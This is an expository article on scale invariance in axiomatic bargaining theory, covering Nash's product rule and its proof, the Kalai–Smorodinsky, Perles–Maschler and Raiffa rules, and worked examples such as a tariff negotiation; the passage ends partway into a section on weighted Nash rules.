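# Scale invariance in bargaining and social choice

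## The bargaining problem and the rescaling axiom

Scale invariance is a condition on rules for sharing the gains from an agreement. If all of one person's possible gains double, measured on that person's utility scale, and everyone else's stay the same, a scale-invariant rule doubles the gain it gives that person and leaves the others' gains unchanged. The condition goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which founded axiomatic bargaining theory. Economists also use it in social choice theory, the study of how a group should choose among outcomes that its members rank differently. In both fields, researchers write down the properties a rule should have, called axioms, and work out which rules satisfy all of them.

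*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) distinguishes two uses of such a rule. It can describe the outcome rational bargainers would reach, which is how Nash intended his own rule, or it can recommend the settlement a fair arbitrator would propose. People who argue about an axiom often have different uses in mind.

### Utility has no natural unit

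Bargaining theorists use utility to measure what people get. Utilities are numbers that represent how much a person prefers one thing to another, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from choices between lotteries. Suppose Sarah would rather spend her holiday in France than in Alaska, and in Alaska than at home. We assign 0 to home and 1 to France. Alaska's number is then the probability at which she is indifferent between going to Alaska for certain and a lottery that gives her France with that probability and home otherwise. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives her an even chance of France, Alaska's number is ½.

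Numbers built this way predict all of Sarah's choices, provided that her preferences are consistent. She must be able to rank any two prospects, and her rankings must not run in a circle. A small change in the odds must not make her preferences jump, and if she likes two prospects equally, she must go on doing so when each comes mixed, at the same odds, with the same third prospect. The utility of a lottery is then the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances:

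$$u[pA + (1-p)B] = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B).$$

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, though. If we assigned 32 to home and 212 to France, Alaska would be at 122 and the predictions would be the same. In general, if $u$ represents a person's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. The factor $a$ sets the unit and $b$ sets the origin, as on a thermometer. Sarah's choices determine only the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes, so the step from home to Alaska is half the step from home to France on every scale.

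None of this compares Sarah with anyone else. Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, give economists' usual view that France may be worth twice as much as Alaska to Sarah, but nobody can meaningfully claim that France is worth more to her than to Piotr. No choice that either of them makes between lotteries would be evidence for or against that claim.

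### From agreements to a set of points

In Nash's model, two people can gain by cooperating, and neither can affect the other without the other's consent. In his example, Bill and Jack barter goods. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, and Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they swap the book for the pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, which is the point (8, 3) on a graph with Bill's gain on one axis and Jack's on the other.

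The disagreement point consists of the utilities people get if they do not agree. Since the origin of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, theorists usually set the disagreement point to zero for everyone, as Nash did, so that utilities measure gains over disagreement. The feasible set $X$ contains every combination of utilities $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that the $n$ people could reach by agreement, except those that give someone less than zero, because that person could refuse and get zero.

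Two assumptions about the shape of $X$ are common. The first is that $X$ is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries make a feasible set convex. Kıbrıs explains this with a couple who must choose between the park and the cinema. Suppose the park gives them utilities (4, 1) and the cinema (1, 3). Neither outing gives both of them at least 2, but tossing a coin to decide does. The utility of a lottery is an average, so the toss is worth (2.5, 2), the midpoint of the line between the two outings. Other odds give the other points on the line. Without lotteries, or if people's attitudes to risk do not follow the averaging formula, the set may not be convex. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys the theory for that case.

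A set is comprehensive if people can always discard utility, meaning that when $x$ is feasible, so is every point that gives each person between zero and what $x$ gives them. Theorists assume this mostly for technical convenience. They also assume that $X$ is closed and bounded, so that a best point exists, and that everyone has something to gain.

The achievable utility of person $i$, written $b_i(X)$ or just $b_i$, is the most that $i$ could get anywhere in the feasible set:

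$$b_i(X) = \max_{x \in X} x_i.$$

Xu and Yoshihara call the list of everyone's achievable utilities the ideal point. Kıbrıs calls a person's achievable utility the "aspiration payoff", and Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, interprets it as the person's ability. People usually cannot all have their achievable utility at once. The fraction of it that an outcome gives a person, $x_i/b_i$, is that person's share. The couple's achievable utilities are 4 and 3, and the coin toss gives them shares of 0.625 and about 0.67.

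A rule $F$ picks an outcome, or a set of outcomes, from every feasible set.

### Rescaling

Let $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be a list of positive factors, one for each person. Write $ax$ for the point $(a_1x_1, \dots, a_nx_n)$ and $aX$ for the set that results when every point of $X$ undergoes this multiplication. A rule satisfies scale invariance if, for every feasible set $X$ and every such list $a$,

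$$F(aX) = aF(X).$$

Suppose that Ada and Ben can divide 100 dollars if they agree on a division and get nothing otherwise, and that for both of them utility is proportional to money. With both gains in dollars, $X$ contains every pair of non-negative numbers that sum to at most 100. If we instead measure Ada's gains in cents, the factors are (100, 1), and her maximum utility goes from 100 to 10,000. A scale-invariant rule that chose (50, 50) before must now choose (5,000, 50), which is still fifty dollars each. A rule that gives the two people equal numbers also starts from (50, 50), but in the new units it chooses roughly (99, 99), so Ada gets 99 cents and Ben gets 99 dollars, even though only the unit for Ada's gains has changed.

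Rescaling a person's utility multiplies what they receive and the most they could achieve by the same factor, so their share of that maximum does not change. Ada's 5,000 out of 10,000 is still a half. In this sense, a scale-invariant rule treats people in proportion to what they could achieve. But the axiom only relates a problem to its own rescaled copies, not Ada to Ben within one problem. A rule that always gives Ada the whole 100 dollars is also scale-invariant, since the shares are 1 and 0 in any units. Any stronger kind of proportionality requires further axioms.

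Shifting the origin of a utility scale is different from rescaling it. Suppose Ada has 500 dollars in the bank and records her total wealth instead of her gain. Every number in her column, including the disagreement point, goes up by 500. A rule that is invariant to shifts of origin (translation invariance) gives her the same gain as before. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* lists independence of utility units and independence of utility origins as two properties, whereas Kıbrıs includes both in his definition of scale invariance. The difference matters because a rule can have one property without the other. Equalising people's gains over disagreement is invariant to shifts but not to rescaling, as Ada's 99 cents show. Setting everyone's disagreement point to zero fixes the origins, so only the units can still vary.

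Homogeneity is weaker than scale invariance because it covers only rescaling everyone by the same factor: $F(\alpha X) = \alpha F(X)$ for every positive number $\alpha$. The rule of equal numbers is homogeneous. If we convert both Ada's and Ben's gains to cents, its outcome changes from (50, 50) to (5,000, 5,000), but the division of the money stays the same. The division changes only when one person's unit changes relative to the other's.

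Not every change to a utility function is a rescaling. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's utility is $1 - t$ and the candidate's is $t$. Doubling the Union's utility to $2(1 - t)$ is a rescaling, so a scale-invariant rule must select the same tariff as before. Replacing the candidate's $t$ with $\sqrt{t}$ is not a rescaling, because it changes the candidate's preferences over lotteries. The candidate still wants a high tariff, but it is now averse to risk and prefers a certain tariff of one half to a coin toss between 0 and 1. A scale-invariant rule may therefore select a different tariff.

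A stronger axiom would require the agreement to depend only on how people rank the certain outcomes, so that any increasing transformation of anyone's utility would leave the agreement unchanged. This requirement is far too demanding. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that for two people, the only rules that satisfy it are those that give everything to one fixed person and the rule that always picks disagreement.

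### Why the unit should not matter

Nash's reason for the axiom follows from the theory of utility he used. After he sets disagreement to zero, each person's utility function is still fixed only up to multiplication by a positive number, and the graph of the problem only "up to changes of scale". He remarks that the numbers in Bill and Jack's table are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jack's by ten changes the gains from swapping the book for the pen from (8, 3) to (8, 30), but Jack still has the same preferences and would reject the same deals. A prediction of their bargain should not depend on the unit, because the unit carries no information about either man.

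Nash did not list this among his numbered assumptions because he thought it obvious; he built it into his setup of the graph. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, made it a separate condition and noted that he was stating it somewhat more explicitly than Nash had.

But the axiom involves more than the choice of units, as two problems in de Clippel (2009), *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, show. In one, each of two bargainers can get up to 4 dollars, and utility equals dollars. In the other, the first bargainer can get up to 16 dollars, and that bargainer's utility equals dollars divided by four. The two problems have the same set of feasible utilities, so any rule defined on feasible sets must choose the same point in both. If it gives the first bargainer 2 dollars in the small problem, it must give that bargainer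 8 in the large one, so the amount the bargainer receives has to quadruple when their real opportunities do.

The conclusion rests on two premises: that units are arbitrary, and that a rule needs no information about a negotiation beyond the set of utilities, whatever goods are involved. De Clippel calls the second premise cardinal welfarism and sees no straightforward argument for it. Anyone who thinks that an increase in one side's prizes should alter the proportions of the deal must reject at least one premise. Supporters of equal gains reject the first, because they hold that utilities can be compared between people. Nakamura welcomes the conclusion on moral grounds, arguing that where people are responsible for what they can achieve, those who achieve more should get more.

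### The other axioms

The remaining conditions concern waste, equal treatment and what happens when the feasible set shrinks or grows.

A rule is weakly efficient if it never chooses an outcome when another feasible outcome is better for everyone. It is strongly efficient if it never chooses an outcome when another feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Ada can get up to 1 and Ben up to 2, regardless of what the other gets. Choosing (1, 1) is consistent with weak efficiency, because no feasible outcome gives Ada more than 1, but not with strong efficiency, because (1, 2) is better for Ben and no worse for Ada.

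Anonymity and strong symmetry both apply to symmetric problems, where swapping people's utilities in every feasible point gives back the same set. Anonymity requires that if the rule chooses an outcome in such a problem, it also chooses every reshuffling of that outcome among the people. Strong symmetry requires that every chosen outcome give everyone the same utility. Suppose two people compete for an indivisible prize, the winner gets 3 and the loser 1, and they cannot draw lots. An anonymous rule may choose both (3, 1) and (1, 3), but a strongly symmetric rule can do no better than (1, 1), which wastes the winner's extra 2. If they can draw lots, (2, 2) becomes feasible, and a strongly symmetric rule can choose it without wasting any utility. Xu and Yoshihara point out that Nash's own symmetry axiom does not distinguish the two requirements, and that they coincide in his setting, where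 the feasible set is convex and the rule picks a single outcome. When the rule picks only one outcome, anonymity implies that reshuffling must leave that outcome unchanged, so everyone must get the same utility.

Contraction independence concerns the loss of options. If the feasible set shrinks from $X$ to $X'$ and at least one chosen outcome survives, then the choice from $X'$ consists of exactly those chosen outcomes that survive:

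$$X' \subset X \ \text{ and } \ X' \cap F(X) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{imply} \quad F(X') = X' \cap F(X).$$

If Ada and Ben would split their 100 dollars evenly, they should still do so after learning that Ada may not take more than 60. Nash did not name this axiom, and most of the literature calls it "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers "contraction independence" because the other name prejudges whether the lost options are relevant. They may well be, since the cap of 60 hurts only Ada, and one could argue that the compromise should shift against her. For rules that choose several outcomes, the formula above is the choice axiom that Kenneth Arrow stated in 1959. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, split it into two halves. The first requires that chosen outcomes stay chosen if they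 are still available, and the second that no previously rejected outcome is chosen alongside them.

Individual monotonicity requires that person $i$ not end up with less when the feasible set grows but the highest utility each other person can achieve stays the same. For example, if a new agreement would give Ada 70 dollars and Ben 50, and the most Ben could get is still 100, Ada should not end up worse off than before. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticised contraction independence and proposed individual monotonicity as its replacement in 1975.

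### One outcome or several

Whether a rule picks one outcome or several depends on the rule and on the shape of the feasible set. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of people's gains, always picks a single point when the set is convex. In the dented set of the indivisible prize, it produces a tie between (3, 1) and (1, 3), which both have the product 3. Xu and Yoshihara note that rules which equalise gains or shares still pick one point there, because they choose the point where a single ray from the origin meets the edge of the set. Maximising the sum of utilities can produce ties even in a convex set, as when Ada and Ben divide 100 dollars and every full division sums to 100.

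When a rule picks several outcomes, $F(aX) = aF(X)$ is an equation between sets. An outcome $x$ is chosen from $X$ exactly when its rescaled copy $ax$ is chosen from $aX$. Many theorems concern only single-valued rules, in particular standard rules, which are weakly efficient, symmetric, and do not depend on anyone's choice of unit or origin.

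## What rescaling, efficiency and anonymity settle on their own

Scale invariance ties every bargaining problem to its rescaled copies, so a scale-invariant rule needs to decide only one problem in each family of copies. The most convenient is the copy in which everyone's achievable utility is 1. We get it by dividing each person's utility by $b_i(X)$, and write $X/b(X)$ for the resulting set, the normalised problem. With the factors $a_i = 1/b_i(X)$, the axiom becomes $F(X/b(X)) = F(X)/b(X)$. Multiplying both sides by $b(X)$ gives

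$$F(X) = b(X)\cdot F\big(X/b(X)\big).$$

In a normalised problem, each person's utility is a share of the most they could get. If Ada could get at most 100 and Ben at most 50, and the rule picks shares of 0.6 and 0.7 in the normalised problem, it must give them 60 and 35 in the original.

Conversely, if we pick any outcome for each normalised problem and use the identity to extend these choices to all other problems, the resulting rule is scale-invariant. This is because $X$ and $aX$ have the same normalised copy and their achievable utilities differ by the factors $a$. Theorists often take this shortcut. Nakamura works out what his axioms imply for people of equal ability, then uses the identity to cover everyone else. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, considers only normalised problems.

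### Problems that rescaling can make symmetric

Suppose a rule picks a single outcome and is also weakly efficient and symmetric. If some list of factors turns $X$ into a symmetric problem, the rule must give everyone the same share of their achievable utility, and that share is the largest they can all have at once.

To see why, suppose that $aX$ is symmetric. Everyone then has the same achievable utility in $aX$, and dividing by it gives the normalised problem, which is therefore symmetric too. The rule must give everyone the same utility in the normalised problem, so it picks a point $(s, \dots, s)$. If a larger equal share were feasible, everyone would prefer it, and the choice would violate weak efficiency. So $s$ is the largest feasible equal share, and by the identity, person $i$ gets $s\,b_i$ in the original problem.

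The simplest case is the set on which the shares sum to at most 1:

$$\frac{x_1}{b_1} + \dots + \frac{x_n}{b_n} \le 1.$$

For two people this is a triangle. Here $n$ people can all have the share $s$ only if $ns \le 1$, so the largest equal share is $1/n$ and each person gets

$$F_i(X) = \frac{b_i}{n}.$$

Suppose Ada and Ben have ten hours of workshop time to divide. Ada earns 10 dollars an hour, Ben earns 5, and both have utility equal to dollars earned. Then $b = (100, 50)$, and every standard rule picks (50, 25). Ada earns twice as much as Ben, in proportion to what each could achieve, but they each get five hours. Equalising their earnings would instead give Ada three hours and twenty minutes and Ben the rest, for about 33 dollars each. Maximising total earnings would give Ada all ten hours. Neither rule is scale-invariant. When utilities are linear in the thing people are dividing, giving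 them utility in proportion to what each could achieve means dividing that thing equally.

In the tariff negotiation that Kıbrıs describes, every standard rule sets the tariff at one half when both sides' utilities are linear, whether or not we double the Union's utility.

Trockel (2009), in *An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution*, states the result using the term "standard": on two-person problems with a straight-line frontier, exactly one standard rule exists, and it picks the midpoint of the line. The midpoint gives each person what they would expect if a coin toss decided who may dictate the agreement, which is half of their maximum achievable utility. The midpoint domination axiom requires a rule to give each person at least this much in every two-person problem, or at least $b_i/n$ when there are $n$ people. On a triangle, only the midpoint satisfies the axiom, because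 the two people's shares of their maximum utilities sum to at most 1, so both can be at least one half only if both are exactly one half. Every standard rule therefore satisfies midpoint domination on triangles, as Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*.

The proportionality result also covers feasible sets with other shapes. If Ada and Ben can reach any point with $(x_1/100)^2 + (x_2/50)^2 \le 1$, normalising gives a quarter of a disc, which is symmetric. Each gets a share of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, so the outcome is about (70.7, 35.4). The result also applies to sets with corners at the origin, $(p, q)$, $(\lambda p, 0)$ and $(0, \lambda q)$, where $\lambda$ lies between 1 and 2. Dividing by $p$ and $q$ makes the set symmetric, so every standard rule picks $(p, q)$ and each person gets a share of $1/\lambda$. The set is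 a triangle when $\lambda$ is 2 and a rectangle when $\lambda$ is 1, in which case both people get their maximum.

Anbarci (1998) used these two consequences as axioms in *Simple Characterization of the Nash and Kalai/Smorodinsky Solutions*. He showed that the midpoint property on straight-line frontiers can replace weak efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance in a characterisation of Nash's rule. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the largest feasible equal share of their maximum gain, he required the rule to choose $(p, q)$ in the second family. The three axioms therefore contribute to these characterisations only what they imply about a few very simple shapes.

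### Rules that choose several outcomes

The argument for equal shares fails if a rule may return several outcomes and has to satisfy only anonymity. Anonymity makes the set of chosen outcomes symmetric in a symmetric problem, but the individual outcomes can be as unequal as we like. One of Nakamura's examples is the rule that returns every weakly efficient point. It is scale-invariant and anonymous, and in the workshop problem it returns the whole line from (100, 0) to (0, 50). Relative utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of the shares, returns the same line, because the shares sum to 1 everywhere on it.

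Another of Nakamura's rules maximises the largest share that anyone gets. In the workshop problem, it returns only (100, 0) and (0, 50). The rule treats Ada and Ben alike, since each gets everything in one of the outcomes, but neither outcome gives them utilities in proportion to what they could achieve. To exclude such rules, we have to require strong symmetry or a single outcome.

### Problems that stay lopsided

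Most problems have no symmetric copy. Take the tariff negotiation again, but with a risk-averse candidate whose utility is $\sqrt{t}$, while the Union's is still $1 - t$. Let the candidate be person 1 and the Union person 2. Then $x_1 = \sqrt{t}$ and $x_2 = 1 - x_1^2$, and if they can discard utility, the feasible set is

$$x_2 \le 1 - x_1^2, \qquad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

Each player's maximum achievable utility is 1, so the problem is already normalised. It is not symmetric, since (0.5, 0.75) is feasible and (0.75, 0.5) is not. No rescaling can make it symmetric, because if one did, the normalised problem would be symmetric as well.

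If we multiply the candidate's utility by 10, the condition becomes $x_2 \le 1 - (x_1/10)^2$ and the maximum achievable utilities become 10 and 1. A scale-invariant rule that picks $(x_1, x_2)$ in the original problem must pick $(10x_1, x_2)$ in the rescaled one, which corresponds to the same tariff.

But scale invariance, weak efficiency and symmetry do not narrow the choice in the first version. For any weakly efficient point, even (1, 0), which gives the candidate everything, we can define a rule that picks that point in the first version, picks its rescaled counterpart in every rescaled copy, and follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in all other problems. This rule satisfies all three conditions. Kıbrıs defines anonymity more strongly, so that swapping the two people's utilities in any problem must swap the outcome. The rule would then have to pick (0, 1) in the mirror image of the first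 version, but it could still pick (1, 0) in the first version itself.

Nobody would defend such a patchwork, but there are also many standard rules with a rationale. Besides Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Trockel lists one by Micha Perles and Michael Maschler and two by Howard Raiffa. Rachmilevitch describes a whole family, due to Joel Sobel, which maximises

$$\left(\tfrac12 x_1^r + \tfrac12 x_2^r\right)^{1/r}$$

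in normalised problems and reaches other problems by rescaling. The number $r$ can be anything up to 1. At 1, the rule is relative utilitarianism, which needs a way to break ties before it counts as single-valued. As $r$ approaches 0, the outcome approaches that of Nash's rule, and as $r$ falls without limit, it approaches equal shares. In the tariff problem, $r = -1$ gives about (0.594, 0.647), compared with about (0.618, 0.618) for equal shares.

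A standard rule can switch between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Rachmilevitch constructs one that uses Nash's rule if some feasible outcome is worse than disagreement for both people and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule otherwise. When the feasible set contains only non-negative utilities, that rule always uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but other standard rules still switch. For instance, a rule could use Nash's rule when the feasible set fills more than 60 per cent of the rectangle with sides $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule otherwise. Neither rescaling nor swapping the two people changes that percentage, so the rule is standard. The tariff problem fills two thirds of its rectangle, so this rule would pick Nash's outcome there.

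Normalisation puts all two-person problems in the same unit square, so Steinerberger can measure how far apart the outcomes of two standard rules can be. For Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the maximum distance is $\sqrt{5}/6$, or about 0.373. It occurs when person 2 can have the full 1 as long as person 1 takes no more than one half, after which the frontier falls in a straight line to (1, 0). Nash's rule picks (0.5, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (⅔, ⅔). Both rules satisfy the three axioms, so only further axioms can decide whether person 1 gets half of their achievable utility or two thirds.

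Relative utilitarianism, a standard rule, can be much further from both, even in a problem that is almost a triangle. Suppose the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.01). The sum of the shares is greatest at (1, 0.01), so person 2 gets one per cent of their maximum achievable utility. On the exact triangle, a version that picks the middle of the tied outcomes would give each person one half. The slight change in the frontier's slope between the triangle and the first example is enough to make the rule violate midpoint domination.

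Continuity would rule out this jump. A rule is continuous if small changes in the feasible set cause only small changes in the outcome, so a continuous standard rule must give nearly equal shares in problems close enough to the triangle. This extends the proportionality result slightly beyond symmetric problems, but how far depends on the rule.

### The Perles–Maschler rule

The rule that Perles and Maschler (1981) proposed in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* is standard but does not generally give equal shares. If the feasible set depends on something that the bargainers will learn tomorrow, one may want to settle today and the other to wait. Perles and Maschler looked for a rule under which both would always want to settle immediately.

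Suppose that Ada and Ben do not yet know what work will come into the workshop. Either Ada will earn 10 dollars an hour and Ben 5, or the reverse, with equal chances. If they wait to find out, they will face one of two triangles, and any standard rule will give them five hours each, so each expects 37.50 dollars. If they negotiate today, they can agree that whoever turns out to be more productive gets all ten hours, which gives each an expected 50 dollars. The set of expected utilities they can reach today has corners at (0, 0), (75, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 75). It is symmetric, so every standard rule picks (50, 50), and both prefer to settle today.

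In lopsided problems, standard rules do not always make an early settlement attractive to both. The Perles–Maschler rule guarantees it through an axiom called superadditivity. Let $R + S$ be the set of all sums of a point in $R$ and a point in $S$. The axiom is

$$F(R + S) \ge F(R) + F(S),$$

where the inequality holds for each person. If tomorrow's set will be $R$ with probability $p$ and $S$ otherwise, the set available today is $pR + (1-p)S$. Scale invariance gives $F(pR) = pF(R)$, so superadditivity means that each person gets at least as much from settling today as they can expect from waiting. Calvo and Gutiérrez (1994), in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games*, list the full set of axioms for two people: strong efficiency, scale invariance, symmetry, superadditivity and a form of continuity. Perles and Maschler proved that exactly one rule satisfies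 them all.

Calvo and Gutiérrez also describe a way to picture the rule. Two points start at opposite ends of the frontier, one at each person's favourite outcome, and move towards each other. As a point moves, one person loses utility at some speed and the other gains it at another, and the product of the two speeds stays constant. The rule picks the place where the points meet. If the frontier of a normalised problem is $x_2 = f(x_1)$, they meet at the $x^*$ for which

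$$\int_0^{x^*} \sqrt{-f'(z)}\,dz = \int_{x^*}^{1} \sqrt{-f'(z)}\,dz.$$

In the tariff problem, $f(z) = 1 - z^2$, so $-f'(z) = 2z$. The integral of $\sqrt{2z}$ from 0 to $x$ is proportional to $x^{3/2}$, so $x^*$ satisfies $(x^*)^{3/2} = \tfrac12$. The outcome is about (0.630, 0.603), at a tariff of about 0.40, which gives the candidate 63.0 per cent of its achievable utility and the Union 60.3 per cent.

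Multiplying the candidate's utility by 10 multiplies both integrals by $\sqrt{10}$, so the points take longer to meet, but still meet at the same tariff. The outcome becomes about (6.30, 0.603), and the shares remain 63.0 and 60.3 per cent.

The departure is small here, but it can be large. Steinerberger examines a set with corners at the origin, (1, 0), (0, 1) and $(1 - \varepsilon^2, 1 - \varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the last corner is (0.9999, 0.99), so both people could get almost their maximum utility. The Perles–Maschler rule gives them about (0.55, 0.995). The long, nearly flat part of the frontier contributes about 0.1 to the integral, while the short, steep part contributes only about 0.01, so the halfway point falls near the middle of the flat part. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the outcome approaches (0.5, 1), even though the set approaches a full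 square, where every standard rule must pick (1, 1). The continuity axiom does not prevent this because it applies only to sets whose frontier has no flat or vertical edges, and the square has both. Person 1 gives up almost half of their achievable utility to bring person 2 from 0.99 to 0.995, which is hard to defend as fair, whatever the merits of superadditivity.

The rule also does not carry over to larger groups. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982), by Perles, proves that the axioms contradict one another even for three people. For two people, the Perles–Maschler outcome can also be described as the end of a path of provisional agreements that starts at disagreement. Along the path, each person gains utility, while the most that each could still get falls. At every point, the ratio of a person's gain to the fall in their maximum is the same for both people.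 Calvo and Gutiérrez drop superadditivity as an axiom and apply this condition to larger groups.

### Repeating the midpoint

One of Raiffa's rules derives more of its solution from the three axioms alone than most rules do. It starts at the disagreement point and gives each person half of the most utility they could achieve, as the axioms would require if the frontier were a straight line. If this midpoint lies inside the feasible set, it becomes the new disagreement point, and the rule repeats the step using the most that each person can now get without making the other worse off. In the tariff problem, the first step leads to (0.5, 0.5), the second to about (0.604, 0.625) and the third to about (0.608, 0.630), where the process has almost converged.

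Trockel argues that this rule, unlike the other known ones, needs no further idea of fairness, because it results from applying the three axioms repeatedly. But his theorem uses a fourth axiom, which requires that people reach the same final outcome whether or not they first secure the midpoint as a provisional agreement. A supporter of equal shares has no reason to accept this axiom. If the candidate and the Union first secure (0.5, 0.5) and then divide what remains by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they end up at about (0.608, 0.630), not (0.618, 0.618). Nash's rule gives nearly the same result from that starting point, (0.608, 0.631), because the part of the frontier still within reach is almost straight, and all standard rules agree on a straight frontier.

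## Nash's rule: maximise the product of gains

On a straight frontier all standard rules agree. Nash's fourth axiom, contraction independence, reduces every convex problem to a straight one, and only one rule then remains. It picks the feasible point at which the product of everyone's gains over disagreement is largest:

$$F(X) = \arg\max_{x \in X}\; x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n.$$

For two people, the Nash product $x_1x_2$ is the area of a rectangle with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at $x$. Freixas and colleagues point out that the rule therefore finds the largest such rectangle that fits inside the feasible set. In a convex set, two different points cannot both maximise the product, because the point halfway between them would have a larger one. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have product 3, but their midpoint, (2, 2), has product 4.

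The rule is scale-invariant because rescaling multiplies every product by the same constant:

$$(a_1x_1)(a_2x_2)\cdots(a_nx_n) = (a_1a_2\cdots a_n)\,(x_1x_2\cdots x_n).$$

If we measure Ada's gains in cents, every product becomes a hundred times as large, so the same point has the largest product.

Nash applied the rule to a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. With the utilities in Nash's table, the product is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball as well, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56.

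Nash also considered bargainers who can pay each other and whose utility is roughly proportional to money. If the numbers in the table were dollars, Bill and Jack would choose the trades with the largest total gain, 18 dollars, and then one would pay the other so that each gained 9 dollars. Multiplying Jack's utilities by ten would not change this payment.

### Nash's proof

By Nash's theorem, this is the only single-valued rule on convex feasible sets that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. To see why, suppose a rule $F$ satisfies all four. In any two-person problem, we can divide each person's utility by what they get at the point with the largest product. That point becomes (1, 1), so no feasible point has a product above 1.

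It follows that no feasible point has a sum above 2. Suppose some point $y$ did. Since the set is convex, we could move from (1, 1) a small fraction $t$ of the way towards $y$ and still be inside the set. The product there would be

$$[1 + t(y_1 - 1)]\,[1 + t(y_2 - 1)] = 1 + t(y_1 + y_2 - 2) + t^2(y_1 - 1)(y_2 - 1).$$

The term in $t$ is positive and outweighs the term in $t^2$ for small enough $t$, so the product would exceed 1, which is impossible. The rescaled set therefore lies inside the triangle of non-negative points with $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.

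The triangle is symmetric, so by symmetry and weak efficiency $F$ must pick (1, 1) there. (Nash used a large square with one side along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, because his feasible sets could include negative utilities.) The rescaled problem lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence $F$ must pick (1, 1) in it too. By scale invariance, $F$ must then pick the corresponding point in the original units, which is the point with the largest product. The same steps work for $n$ people, with $x_1 + \dots + x_n \le n$ in place of the triangle.

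In the tariff negotiation with the risk-averse candidate, the product is $x_1(1 - x_1^2)$. Its derivative, $1 - 3x_1^2$, is zero at $x_1 = 1/\sqrt3$, so the outcome is about (0.577, 0.667), at a tariff of one third. Multiplying the candidate's utility by 10 changes the outcome to about (5.77, 0.667) but leaves the tariff at one third. Either way, the candidate gets 57.7 per cent of its maximum achievable utility and the Union gets 66.7 per cent.

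The triangle in the proof explains why these shares are unequal. In the original units of the tariff problem, its corners are at (0, 0), (1.155, 0) and (0, 1.333), and its sloping side touches the frontier at Nash's outcome. Each party gets exactly half of the most it could achieve in the triangle. But the real frontier curves away from the straight line and stops at 1 for both, so the Union's half of 1.333 is a larger share of its real maximum than the candidate's half of 1.155. Nash's rule thus gives people utility in proportion to what they could achieve if they could keep trading utility at the rate that holds at the agreement, and does not directly take into account what they could really achieve.

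### Percentage gains and losses

The proof also yields a second kind of proportionality. Let $x^*$ be Nash's outcome and $y$ any other feasible point. In the rescaled problem, $y$ becomes the list of ratios $y_i/x_i^*$, and these sum to at most $n$. Subtracting 1 from each ratio gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i - x_i^*}{x_i^*} \le 0.$$

Each term is the percentage by which a person's gain from the agreement would change. If we move away from Nash's outcome, the percentage gains and losses therefore sum to at most zero. Engineers who divide capacity in communication networks call an allocation with this property proportionally fair. Raising the tariff from one third to one half would give the candidate 22.5 per cent more utility and the Union 25 per cent less. Lowering it to one quarter would give the Union 12.5 per cent more and the candidate 13.4 per cent less. These percentages are the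 same whatever units we use to measure utility.

Only Nash's outcome has the property. If the ratios $y_i/x_i^*$ sum to at most $n$, their average is at most 1. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their average, so the product of the ratios is at most 1, and $y$ cannot have a larger Nash product than $x^*$.

Convexity matters here. In the contest for the indivisible prize without lots, moving from (3, 1) to (1, 3) leaves the product unchanged but reduces one person's gain by 67 per cent and raises the other's by 200 per cent.

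John Harsanyi stated the same fact in another form in 1959, in a lemma that *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel, 2004) starts from. Nash's outcome is the only one that, in some choice of units, both maximises the sum of gains and makes everyone's gains equal. These are the units used in the proof, where the outcome is (1, 1). Someone who wants the largest total and someone who wants equality could therefore both endorse Nash's outcome, but only if they accepted units that we cannot choose until we know the outcome. Anyone who believes that utilities are comparable between people will already have units in mind, and these will usually be different.

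### Unequal weights

Nash interpreted symmetry as the assumption that the bargainers are equally skilled. If we give it up, weighted Nash rules become possible. They maximise

$$x_1^{w_1}x_2^{w_2}\cdots x_n^{w_n},$$

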